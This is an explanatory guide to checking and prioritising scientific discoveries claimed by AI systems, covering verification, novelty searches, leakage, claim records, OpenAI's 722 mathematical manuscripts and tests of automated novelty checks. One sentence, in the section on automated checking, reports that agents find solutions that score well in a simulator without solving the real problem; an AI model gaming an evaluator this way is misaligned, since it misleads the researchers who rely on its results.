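# How to check and prioritise scientific discoveries claimed by AI systems

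## What an AI discovery claim is and why checking it is the slow step

A discovery claim is a statement that an artificial intelligence (AI) system has found something true or useful that nobody knew before. The finding may be a mathematical proof, a faster algorithm, a pattern in a dataset, a new material or an explanation of how a disease works. Such claims are older than chatbots. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, reports that by 2009 a "robot scientist" called Adam had become the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge on its own.

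Today's claims come mostly from large language models, which are trained on vast amounts of text to write text and code. Developers run them as agents that plan their own steps, use databases and other software, and work for hours without a person directing each move. In September 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced that its agents had solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI said the work took 88 hours, according to La Opinión's *La disputa entre matemáticos que aviva el temor* (2026). The body that offers a prize for the solution said the problem looked solved but its review would take time. Hindustan Times' *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers* reports that OpenAI then published answers to more than 300 open mathematical questions in a single day.

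Experts cannot read everything that arrives at this rate. Someone, perhaps a journal editor, research funder or laboratory head, has to decide which claims deserve an expert's time and which to believe.

### Four questions about one result

Any discovery claim raises four questions that have to be answered separately: whether the result is correct, whether it is new, whether it matters, and who or what deserves the credit.

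Suppose a shipbuilder asks an AI system for an alloy that seawater will not corrode. A laboratory makes the alloy the system proposes, and it does not corrode during a year in brine. The claim is correct, but the same recipe appears in a 1974 patent, so it is not new. The system then proposes a second alloy, which passes the same test and appears in no patent. This claim is correct and new, but the alloy is of little use because it contains so much platinum that it is too expensive for any shipyard to buy. If the prompt for the second alloy had included a hint from an engineer's unpublished notes about which metals to combine, the system would have a much weaker claim to have discovered it, even though the alloy would be the same.

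Reviewers of scientific papers have long assessed correctness, novelty and importance. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, argues that correctness (Ma's word is validity) often takes the most work. A reviewer who knows the field can often form a first opinion on novelty and importance from an abstract and a figure, but to decide whether a claim holds, they must trace a long chain of reasoning through evidence, methods and assumptions, some of them unstated. The argument is persuasive about correctness but may be too optimistic about novelty, because earlier work is sometimes inaccessible to reviewers.

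Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran into this problem in September 2026. It had set 950 agents to search a database of DNA sequences for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. In 21 hours the agents found 3,500 and narrowed them to the 20 most compelling, and one agent flagged a repeating DNA pattern beside the gene for an odd-looking enzyme. Anthropic's chief executive wrote that the company suspected a new gene-editing mechanism. But its researchers had not determined what the sequences do, and no peer-reviewed journal had published the work, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had just finished a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said that his own unpublished research described the same signatures. His team had also been sharing that research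 with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

Mestre's objection is about novelty and credit, not correctness. If the two groups worked independently, the overlap makes the pattern more likely to be real. Whether the pattern matters depends on what the sequences do, which would take a separate experiment to find out.

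AI companies present their systems as discoverers in their own right, where earlier generations would have called them instruments, like the microscope. MIT Technology Review Japan's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* contrasts this with the view that new knowledge comes from collaboration and a growing stock of tools. Someone checking a claim can leave open the philosophical question of who deserves credit, but needs to know what the people supplied and what the system supplied, because that history is the best guide to whether the system could do it again.

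### The terms

A candidate is one output of an AI system that nobody has checked yet. Verification means checking that a result is correct as stated, for example that a proof holds or that code gives the reported number. Validation means testing a result against the world, usually by experiment. A bug-free simulation of a battery can pass verification but fail validation because the battery it describes does not work when built and tested. *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (Cornelio, Ito and colleagues, 2025) uses "verification" for both, so readers who see "verified" in an announcement should find out which kind of check was done.

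An evaluator is a program that scores candidates automatically, for instance by running each one and timing it.

The denominator is the number of problems, hypotheses or runs that a system attempted, including failures, from which its makers picked the successes they announced. In Anthropic's search, the denominator includes the 3,500 enzymes as well as the one that made the news. The base rate is the share of candidates, before any screening, that are valid. It strongly affects how far to trust a positive test. For example, a test might pass every valid candidate and wrongly pass one invalid candidate in twenty. If 500 of 1,000 candidates are valid, all 500 pass along with 25 invalid ones, so one pass in 21 is wrong. If only 10 of the 1,000 are valid, the same test passes those 10 along with about 50 invalid ones, so roughly five passes in six are wrong.

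Leakage means that a system's training data, tools or prompts contained the answer or strong hints to it. This is the worry behind the Navier–Stokes dispute. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge, who worked for Anthropic, and they kept their drafts in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Buckmaster asked whether those drafts could have fed OpenAI's result, but stressed that he was not accusing anyone. OpenAI said that no person or AI at the company had seen the other teams' work before publication. At first it added that it could not rule out that anonymised usage data had contributed to its models, though it thought this unlikely. Days later it said that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the system. La Opinión treats the facts as still uncertain, which seems right because outsiders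 cannot inspect the training data.

### What settles each kind of claim

No single procedure works for every field. In *Science’s biggest AI challenge isn’t discovery*, Cory-Wright writes that, broadly, physics relies on mathematical consistency and repeatable experiments, biology on laboratory tests, and medicine on clinical trials. The table below sorts claims by the kind of result.

| Kind of claim | Check that settles it | Rough cost | Rough duration |
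|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | A computer checks a formal version line by line, and a mathematician confirms that the formal statement matches the claim; otherwise experts read the proof | Little computing; mostly expert time | Minutes to hours by machine; weeks or far longer by reading |
| Algorithm or design | Run it on tests that its maker did not choose; build and measure a physical design | Computing time; far more for hardware | Hours to days for code; months for hardware |
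| Finding from data | Repeat the analysis from the raw data, then try it on fresh data | Analyst's time; more if someone must collect new data | Days to weeks; months or years with new data |
| Material | Make it, then measure its structure and properties | Laboratory time, instruments, sometimes scarce elements | Days to months |
| Biological hypothesis | Experiments in cells and animals; clinical trials for a treatment | Modest for a first test in cells; about $2.6 billion to bring a drug to market | Weeks to months for cells; about a decade for a drug |

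Only the drug figures are based on published estimates, which come from *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026). The other entries are order-of-magnitude estimates, and individual cases will fall outside them. The $2.6 billion covers the whole process of bringing a drug to market and is a "capitalised" cost, which means it includes the return that investors forgo while they wait.

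The checks themselves can go wrong. In 1924 the astronomer Walter Adams claimed to have confirmed general relativity's prediction that gravity shifts light towards the red. Cornelio and colleagues recount that his measurements and assumptions were both flawed, and that experiments corrected the mistake only decades later. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues more generally that physical tests in the natural sciences are slow and partial, and that their results also need interpreting.

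### Cheap candidates, slow checks

The philosopher Karl Popper held that science advances by conjectures and refutations. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (July 2026), an essay based on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, argues that AI agents have made conjectures abundant and relatively cheap, while refutations still depend on laboratories and institutions and remain slow and costly.

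In the essay's best-known example, José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London spent most of a decade working out how a family of drug-resistant bacteria spreads resistance. In 2024, before they had published, Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist, DeepMind's system for generating hypotheses. Within two days it returned five ranked explanations, and the top one matched the team's finding. The result is impressive, though this is the company's own account. But Penadés could recognise the right answer at once because his laboratory had already done the experiments. Anyone else would still have had to decide which of the five explanations to test.

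Cost explains much of the gap. Tomašev and colleagues, who also work at Google DeepMind, argue that the cost of generating another hypothesis is approaching zero, while physical testing will cost about the same as it does now unless someone invests heavily in laboratories. Software can already predict millions of new crystal structures, but chemists still have to make them. Some tests do get cheaper. The price of sequencing a human genome, for example, has fallen by several orders of magnitude. But the inflation-adjusted cost of developing an approved drug has roughly doubled every nine years. Researchers call this trend Eroom's Law, reversing the name of Moore's Law, which describes the steady improvement of computer chips.

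Ma adds that writing a plausible paper used to take expertise and months of labour, which worked as a rough filter because few people would spend that effort on nothing. AI removes the effort, so the filter no longer works. Each reader still has to check the paper separately, by reconstructing the argument from the prose. Plausibility is also a poorer guide to AI-generated ideas than to human ones. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) cites a comparison in which the AI-generated ideas lost more of their apparent quality once researchers carried them out.

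The best figures on the size of the backlog come from a survey of 637 scientists in *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026). About 44 percent said that their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years towards later stages such as experiments and data collection, and 41 percent said that their stock of untested hypotheses had grown. Respondents reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. Codreanu told Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that among those who save time, 89 percent spend more than a tenth of the saved time checking AI outputs, and 46 percent spend more than a quarter. The survey is better evidence of the direction of the change than of its size, because the figures are self-reported, the respondents came from online panels that may have over-represented frequent AI users, and Google co-produced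 the study.

Experts spend time before an AI system generates ideas as well as after. Infobae's *La IA ya propone las ideas de los científicos* (2026) retells a case from the journal *Nature*. Anna Pertl, a doctoral student at the Whitehead Institute in Massachusetts, asked Co-Scientist for ways to attack MYC, a protein that runs out of control in most cancers. She and a colleague first spent almost an hour correcting the system's interpretation of the question, which treated the protein clusters they wanted to target as the drug. The system then went through more than 700 papers overnight, produced 108 strategies and discarded 107. Weeks later she ran the request again with the time and budget of a real doctorate, and the system returned no viable hypothesis. The one idea left from the first run may still be good, but the 107 rejections can't show whether it is, because a system's ranking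 of its own ideas is neither verification nor validation.

### The case for automated checking

AI is already speeding up some of the checking in mathematics and computer science. An agent can write a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every line, and programs can score other programs by running them. Ding and colleagues point to systems such as FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, in which a language model proposes code and an evaluator determines which code is kept. They conclude that results deserve trust when an outside check of this kind, rather than the model's own opinion, determines whether they are accepted.

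The reply is weaker in other fields. Cornelio and colleagues doubt that the Lean route extends to natural science, because natural science has no agreed axioms (quantum mechanics and the theory of gravity contradict each other) and translating an informal claim into formal language can introduce errors. Simulations can weed out weak candidates, but they simplify the world, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that agents are good at finding solutions that score well in a simulator without solving the real problem. Existing records, such as hospital data, mostly reveal correlations and cannot establish causes by themselves.

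The remaining option is robots. Several companies are building automated laboratories, and the US National Science Foundation has put $100 million towards a network of them. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford University, told Hall that such laboratories handle a limited range of work, mostly some kinds of chemistry, and that experiments on animals are much harder to automate. Google DeepMind concedes that even a perfect robot has to wait for cells to grow.

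Ma goes further and doubts that better AI alone can close the gap between generating claims and checking them in any field. Ma argues that careless or dishonest users will keep exploiting any system that rewards plausible papers, and that a checker has to work through claims one at a time while a generator produces them in bulk. The argument about incentives is strong, but the one about speed seems weaker where the checker is a program, because a computer can run a million timing tests about as readily as it can write a million programs. The speed argument does hold for arguments in prose and for claims that need laboratory work. Progress will therefore probably be faster in fields where computers can check the claims, as Tomašev and colleagues also expect.

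A quick check also depends on having enough material to work from. Of the 24 research systems that Ding and colleagues could examine, 83 percent had released code, but only 38 percent provided the random seeds or logs that an outsider needs to reproduce a run, and only 38 percent reported any method for checking novelty. The novelty figure is less reliable because the people coding the papers agreed less often about it. Most of these systems do computational research, where checking ought to be easiest.

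### The order of work

Because some checks take more time and resources than others, a sensible order is to record, search, screen, rank and then test. Recording comes first because every later step depends on it. The record states exactly what the claim is, which system produced it, from which prompts, and out of how many attempts. A search for earlier work comes next, since an afternoon of reading can save a month of laboratory work. Screening then discards candidates with errors that a person, or a language model acting as an automated reviewer, can find in a quick reading.

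The remaining candidates will usually still outnumber the available experts and instruments, so someone has to rank them. *Scaling Science* (2026) treats this as a question of which experimental information is worth acquiring next and how much to spend on it. Some AI systems rank their own hypotheses, but the MYC case suggests that these rankings also need checking. Testing comes last because it takes the most resources per candidate, but it can come earlier when a test takes few resources. For example, when a proof arrives already written in Lean, running the checker takes less time than deciding whether the theorem deserves attention.

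## Recording a claim so that others can check it

A one-sentence announcement of a discovery does not give others enough information to check it. They need a claim record, a short document that states exactly what is claimed and how the result was produced. The developer is best placed to write one. If the developer has not done so, whoever assesses the claim can fill in what is public and ask for the rest.

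A useful record has eight entries: the exact claim, the evidence, the model and tools, the human contribution, the amount of computing used, the total number of attempts (including failures), the checks done so far, and a way to submit corrections.

### What each entry is for

The claim has to be stated exactly because a paper's title can suggest more than its result shows. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) surveys 38 groups of AI-written mathematical papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. One of them claims universal computation in Navier–Stokes flows, which suggests that a moving fluid can act as a computer. But the argument starts from a chosen flow and then defines the outside force on the fluid as whatever makes the equations balance. The theorem may well be true, but it is about fluids under specially designed forces. Similarly, a claim about an alloy needs to state the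 composition, the temperature and the length of the test.

The evidence is whatever an outsider would need to repeat the check, such as the full proof, the code, the raw data or the laboratory protocol. It should be in a fixed version, or reviewers may disagree because they are looking at different versions. A record of the model, its tools and the prompts lets others try to reproduce the result and shows where leakage could have occurred, for example if the model could search the web.

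To prevent misplaced credit, the entry on human contribution lists who chose the problem, who gave hints, who edited the text and whose earlier ideas the result uses. Around the start of August 2026, OpenAI published ten results from an early version of its Astra model, on problems that it said had seen no progress for at least a decade. Scientific American reported that experts who read the paper found that two of the most exciting results used ideas from the recent literature without citing them properly.

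The compute entry lets others estimate what a repeat would cost, if its unit is clear. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of finding the solutions at roughly $2,000. This seems to be a total for all ten problems, but Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, took it to mean up to $2,000 for each, which would make the total as much as ten times higher.

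Willison also pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent that money on without success. Those failures should be counted in the success rate, which matters most when nobody has checked the results. Suppose a model proves 300 theorems correctly and, whenever it fails, has a 5 percent chance of writing a wrong proof that looks right. If it tried 400 problems, it would return about 5 wrong proofs among 305. If it tried 4,000, it would return about 185 wrong proofs among 485, more than a third of the total. Once a proof has been completely checked, the number of failures no longer matters, because it doesn't affect whether that proof is correct. Tests of patterns in data are less conclusive, so the number of attempts still matters for them.

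The entry on checks should name the checker and the part checked. Xie describes a manuscript claiming that at most three mutually unbiased bases, a kind of quantum measurement, can exist in six dimensions. Its formal proof in Lean covers only the weaker result that there are at most five. Someone who read "formalised" beside the title could easily assume that a computer had checked the main claim.

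Finally, a corrections process lets readers report errors and learn when a result has failed. Numbered versions and a list of the other results that depend on it both help.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI put 722 mathematical manuscripts in a public repository on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It grouped them into 372 families, each of which may contain a main result, alternative proofs and consequences. Most of the results came from one fixed procedure and used, on average, about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* adds that nearly all of them came from a single agent answering a single prompt. The exceptions include the paper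 on the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. People edited that paper to make it more readable.

OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to the model. The 372 families equal about 9 percent of that number, which isn't a success rate because OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The rest may include correct but minor answers as well as failures. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said that OpenAI should also publish the problems its model could not solve, which the company says number in the thousands.

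His comments appear in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), which also reports another doubt about the denominator. Several mathematicians found some of the questions so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they suspected the model had written them itself. OpenAI did not reply when a journalist asked about this. If the suspicion is right, the figure of 4,000 is less informative than it seems, because a system that writes its own questions can favour ones it is likely to be able to answer.

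The first corrections came within a day. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch, which tracks withdrawn research. The error broke an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. The company attached a notice to each and revised 14 more, repairing proofs, correcting statements and clarifying what each result depended on. These 17 manuscripts are about 2 percent of the release, but that figure is a poor estimate of the true error rate because readers had had so little time to find errors.

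Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) gives the count after the withdrawals. At the end of November, Infobae still counted three withdrawals, though it relied largely on October reports. The list of errors is probably incomplete. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that an automated reviewer found a mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints, although the main conclusions still held after revision.

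Many readers could not get as far as looking for errors. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), an academic describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and said that as a journal editor he would have put it straight in the bin. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field, thought seven of them relevant and found only one with a formal proof. Peter Woit of Columbia University complained in the blog post *Slopocalypse* that the repository was so disorganised that he had scrolled through long lists before realising they were only a fraction of the papers.

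Other mathematicians were delighted. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that a person who had proved the zeta function result would instantly win a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. Michael Douglas of Harvard University called the release the start of a new era. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile noticed that the papers he looked at cited other people's work better. Even Sutherland expected most of the results to turn out correct or fixable. The praise and the complaints are compatible, since a badly written paper can contain an important theorem. But enthusiasm in the first few days is weak evidence that the proofs are right, because nobody could have read more than a few closely.

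### Two disputed facts

Accounts conflict on who found the sign error. Infobae credits outside experts, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that it found the problems in an internal audit. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* credits researchers with finding errors in some papers and OpenAI with identifying the sign error. These accounts could both be partly true, for instance if an outsider reported one mistake and an audit then traced its effects. If an audit caught the error, that would be some evidence that OpenAI's own checks work, although an audit before publication would have been more useful.

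Reports also differ on how much of the work is unverified. Infobae and Techno-Science report that about 42 percent of the main results had a Lean version, which leaves 58 percent without one. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* reports 300 formalised results, which is also 42 percent if the total is 722 manuscripts. Fakti.bg, citing Retraction Watch, reports a company representative's estimate that about half of the results came out without full verification. That estimate and the 58 percent may count different things, since a person can check a proof that nobody has formalised.

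The 42 percent figure is more useful because it refers to a specific kind of check, but it may overstate how many headline claims a computer has checked. Among the 38 prominent families in Xie's survey, 19 were labelled as having their headline result covered by Lean, and two of those labels were based on partial inspection. In five others, Lean covered only companion results. Xie did not run any of the Lean files, and the repository's own catalogue listed their review status as "unchecked".

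### Rules for releasing AI-generated mathematics

Mathematicians had been drafting rules for months before the release. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, published in June 2026 with the endorsement of the International Mathematical Union, calls for papers to include a section disclosing the tools and computing resources used. It holds human authors solely responsible for correctness and citations, and insists on peer-reviewed publication, with press releases and blog posts only in support.

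These rules work when every paper has an author who understands it, but much of OpenAI's output had no such author. The company approached several mathematicians about joining an advisory board. The mathematicians instead set up an independent, unpaid group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Its nine members include Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten.

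AGMAI asked mathematicians what responsible release would look like and received more than 600 replies before publishing its recommendations on 29 September 2026. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* recommends the usual route of a preprint, a journal and talks if a mathematician fully understands a paper and takes responsibility for it. If nobody understands the paper yet, the company should do more of the work itself. AGMAI's list for these papers covers nearly everything in a claim record, including how the company chose its problems and how many comparable problems the model failed to solve.

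In September, more than two dozen Fields Medallists warned in an open letter, "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics", that the AI industry's rush to solve problems threatened the purpose of mathematics, according to Hindustan Times. Better records would not answer this objection, because a proof can be perfectly documented without improving anyone's understanding of the subject.

Thirty-two mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard on 22 and 23 October, after the release. In their *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (Harvard Center of Mathematical Sciences and Applications, 2026), they recommend that authors either state who did what or collectively understand their paper in detail and answer for its claims, whatever checks a computer has run. They also want departments to put less weight on who proved a result first and to give credit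 for turning a verified AI proof into readable mathematics.

The three sets of recommendations differ most on companies' involvement. AGMAI asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use, while the Harvard participants favour lasting partnerships with industry. The Leiden text would allow collaborations that meet the same standards as academic work. The three also differ on where results should appear. The Leiden text puts peer-reviewed outlets first, AGMAI wants AI output in repositories that no AI company controls, and the Harvard report welcomes new repositories alongside traditional publication.

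AGMAI's rules are the most useful for someone checking a claim because they are specific enough to test a release against. But the group cannot enforce them, and OpenAI followed them only in part. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* and Tom's Hardware describe several of the ways OpenAI fell short.

| AGMAI's request | OpenAI's October release |
|---|---|
| Cite related ideas and write readable papers | Uneven; OpenAI promised better citations and explanations in future |
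| Use a repository that no AI company controls, with recorded changes | OpenAI's own GitHub repository, with earlier versions kept public |
| Name the model and publish the prompts | Neither |
| Summarise the model's reasoning | Summaries for 10 of the 372 families |
| Give the time and estimated cost for each result | An average only |
| Formalise where possible and state what is formalised | Lean versions of about 42 percent of main results, with a catalogue |
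| Say how many comparable problems the model failed on | The total posed, without a list of failures |
| Support and fund human understanding | Workshops and conferences promised, without dates |
| Stop testing advanced problems on unreleased models | Testing will continue |

Woit wrote that OpenAI had completely ignored the recommendations. That is too harsh, since OpenAI provided the Lean files, the version history and the total number of problems posed, but it left out what outsiders would need to repeat the work. Sutherland said that people should treat the claim of one agent and one prompt as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results. According to ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují*, AGMAI called the release the beginning of human understanding of the work and left it to mathematicians to judge how well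 OpenAI had followed its advice.

### The argument for early release

OpenAI calls the manuscripts raw research data and said from the start that some unformalised results could contain errors. It argues that the release lets others make progress, and it has promised to withdraw anything it cannot fix. It also plans to keep testing its models on mathematics because AI could eventually give researchers new tools for discovery.

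AGMAI's own rules partly support this defence. They call on companies to release significant results as soon as possible, and they allow unformalised proofs if formalisation would take too long, as long as the company clearly states the proofs' status. Secrecy also causes problems. In September OpenAI had said that its model had resolved more than 100 open problems but had not named them, and mathematicians complained that they could not check the claim. A doctoral student working on one of those problems would have good reason to want the answer immediately, even in a rough draft.

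The Association for Human Mathematics, a professional body that keeps its own research free of AI, rejects the argument altogether. In *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’* in The Indian Express, the association calls the publication of more than 700 files at once a demonstration of power and urges mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, made the narrower criticism that OpenAI should have announced the manuscripts with Lean verification first.

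Townsend's order seems better for most readers. It would have more than halved the number of papers released at first and probably kept out the three that were withdrawn, but it would have delayed the rest. Speed matters most to people already working on the same problems, and OpenAI could have sent them early drafts while it kept checking.

### A claim record for one manuscript

The Vlasov–Maxwell manuscript, in family 362, is a good example because it has both a Lean version and a reasoning summary. The equations describe a cloud of charged particles moving under the electric and magnetic fields that the particles themselves create, with relativity included. The manuscript claims that a smooth starting state, however large, leads to a solution that stays smooth for all time.

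The danger is that a particle's momentum might grow without limit in a finite time. As Xie describes it, the argument limits the total push a particle receives over a short interval, without limiting the force at every instant. Each doubling of the momentum *P* therefore takes at least *c*/log *P*, where *c* is a constant. After *k* doublings, log *P* is roughly proportional to *k*, so successive doublings take at least some fixed multiple of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. These minimum times shrink, but their sum grows without limit, so the momentum cannot become infinite in a finite time.

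| Entry | What is known | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Exact statement | Smooth solutions for all time to the three-dimensional relativistic Vlasov–Maxwell equations, for large starting data | The theorem copied word for word, with every hypothesis |
| Evidence | Manuscript, Lean files and an abridged reasoning summary in OpenAI's repository | The exact version under review |
| Model and tools | An unreleased, unnamed OpenAI model | Model name, prompt, and any search or other tools |
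| Human contribution | Probably one prompt to one agent, as for nearly all the results | Who chose the problem and who edited the text |
| Earlier work | A related method by Cheverry and Ibrahim, which the reasoning summary cites six times and the paper omits | A corrected citation and an account of what is new |
| Compute | No figure for this result; the average was about three hours of ChatGPT Pro | Time and cost for this result, including failed attempts |
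| Denominator | About 4,000 problems posed | The failures, and the number of attempts at this problem |
| Checks so far | Lean label for the main result on 11 October 2026; review status "unchecked"; Xie did not run the files | An independent run, and an expert's comparison of the formal statement with the theorem |
| Corrections | OpenAI posts new versions and keeps the old ones public | A contact for errors and a list of results that depend on this one |

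## Finding out whether the result is already known

Once the claim is on record, the next step is to find out whether anyone has made it before. One earlier paper is enough to prove that the result is already known. A checker who finds none can report only that no earlier source turned up in the likely places, because no search can prove that a result is new, so the quality of the search matters.

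### How to search

The first step is to split the claim into separate assertions, because most claims mix old and new. For example, an AI system might claim that an alloy survives a year in seawater because a protective film forms on its surface. The alloy's composition, its survival and the explanation are separate assertions. An old patent might cover the composition and a naval report might cover the survival, while the explanation is new. Someone who searches only for the whole claim may miss both documents.

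Each claim needs a search under several wordings, including older ones. Stainless steel was once called "rustless steel", and reverse transcriptase appears in older papers as RNA-dependent DNA polymerase. An AI system can also invent a name for a method that already has one, so it helps to search for what the method does rather than the system's name for it. It also helps to look for more general results, because a theorem about all fluids can answer a question about one fluid without mentioning it.

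The next step is to ask people who work on the problem. A narrow question, such as "Do you know of a proof of this exact statement?", usually gets a more useful answer than "Does this result seem new?"

The last step is to test for leakage. The checker lists every source available to the system, such as web pages, uploaded files, hints in the prompt and the training data, then repeats the run without the suspected source. This can mean turning off web access or using an older model whose training ended before the source appeared. If the system still produces the result, it did not need that source. If it fails to do so over several runs, the source probably helped, although an older model may also fail because it is weaker.

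### What the search can find

A result is new if no earlier source contains it or its most important steps. If an earlier source exists but the system had no access to it, the system found the result independently. If the system took the answer from that source, the result was retrieved. A system can also combine published steps that nobody had put together before.

A result that an AI system discovered independently can look identical, when written up, to one it retrieved, and a reviewer can distinguish them only by checking the history of the run. The difference hardly matters to an engineer who just wants an alloy that works, but a funder deciding whether to give the system an unsolved problem needs to know which occurred, because the system can only retrieve solutions that somebody else has already found.

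Recombining existing ideas is a real contribution, and much human research consists of it. But it needs citations, or readers will credit the system with ideas it took from others.

### Ten Erdős problems that were already solved

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more. The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of such problems, and Weil said these had been open for decades. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that tracks the problems, called the claim "a dramatic misinterpretation". On his site, "open" means only that Bloom does not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published papers that he had missed.

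Weil deleted the post, and the researchers involved admitted the mistake. They had treated a list of open problems as proof that nobody had solved them. One message to Bloom beforehand would have corrected this.

GPT-5's literature search was still useful. The Decoder says this kind of search is most valuable where papers are scattered or use inconsistent terms, and the mathematician Terence Tao considers such tedious work the most immediate use of AI in mathematics. A checker can therefore give a language model each claim and ask for earlier sources. Someone then has to read those sources, because models sometimes invent references.

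### How well automated checks work

Most AI systems that generate research ideas include a novelty check, which helps decide which ideas get more computing time. Typically, software searches a collection of papers and a language model judges whether any of them is too similar to the idea. In *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested seven existing checks and their own new one, ClaimNov, on 1,060 research proposals that they had good reason to classify as new or already known.

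The team made 400 of the proposals by having a language model disguise 100 recent papers in four ways each. The lightest disguise changed only the voice, while the heaviest rebuilt the argument from a different theoretical starting point. A good check should reject a disguised paper when the original is in its library and accept it when the original is removed. Another 400 were AI-generated ideas that researchers later published at least in part, and a check should accept these. The team made 160 more by rewriting papers in which a peer reviewer had said that earlier work already established one of the contributions. The last 100 each combined a new idea with one old contribution, and a check should keep these while naming the source of the old contribution.

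ClaimNov splits each proposal into one to four claims and labels each as a problem, a method, a resource or a result. It then finds the most similar claims of the same type in earlier papers, usually 10 to 40. A language model rates how fully each earlier claim covers the new one, from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (fully covered). ClaimNov converts these ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and averages them, giving each earlier claim half the weight of the one ranked above it.

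The weighted average doesn't distinguish a claim that someone has already published in full from one that partly resembles a lot of earlier work. If a claim has one complete match and nine unrelated ones, the complete match has a weight of 1 and all the weights (1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on) add up to almost 2, so the average is about 1/2. Ten matches that each get the middle rating of 3 also average 1/2. To avoid this problem, ClaimNov shows a stronger language model the full list of matches and has it make the final decision. ClaimNov caught 367 of the disguised papers with this step and 349 without it.

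The table gives results for ClaimNov and four of the existing checks. There are 380 disguised papers because the team could not build a proper library for the other 20.

| Check | Disguised papers rejected, original in library (of 380) | Disguised papers rejected, original removed (of 380) | Later-published ideas rejected | Hybrids kept (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter by Si and colleagues | 380 | 359 | 96% | 0 |
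| AI Scientist, version 1 | 380 | 91 | 52% | 18 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 85 | 0 | 0% | 100 |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 3.8% | 76 |
| ClaimNov | 367 | 18 | 1.5% | 91 |

The filter by Si and colleagues caught every disguised paper, but only because it rejected almost everything. AutoResearchClaw, which compares wording, missed most papers once a model had reworded them. CoI-Agent was the strongest existing check, and Liu and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between it and ClaimNov on whole proposals. ClaimNov's advantage is clearer on the hybrids, where it kept 91 and CoI-Agent kept 76. A simple claim-by-claim baseline that the team built kept 83, so splitting proposals into claims may account for part of the gain.

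Splitting a proposal into claims is useful only if one known claim doesn't cause the whole proposal to be rejected. When the team made ClaimNov reject any proposal with a central claim that seemed to be known, it caught all 380 disguised papers but also rejected 57 percent of the ideas that researchers later published.

ClaimNov is much worse at identifying the earlier paper. It ranked the right paper first for only 25 of the 100 hybrids, whereas an ordinary keyword search using the whole proposal did so for 74. A person checking a claim would do better to search by keyword for possible earlier sources and then compare them with the claim, assertion by assertion.

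The test was also easier than a real search. The check compared each disguised paper with a library of at most 20 papers, which included the original whenever the check was supposed to find it. A real search has to find the original among millions of papers. ClaimNov compared proposals with abstracts, so it would miss a result that the abstract leaves out. All the papers were about AI and in English, and the same model wrote the disguises and judged them. The 97 percent catch rate is therefore probably close to the best case.

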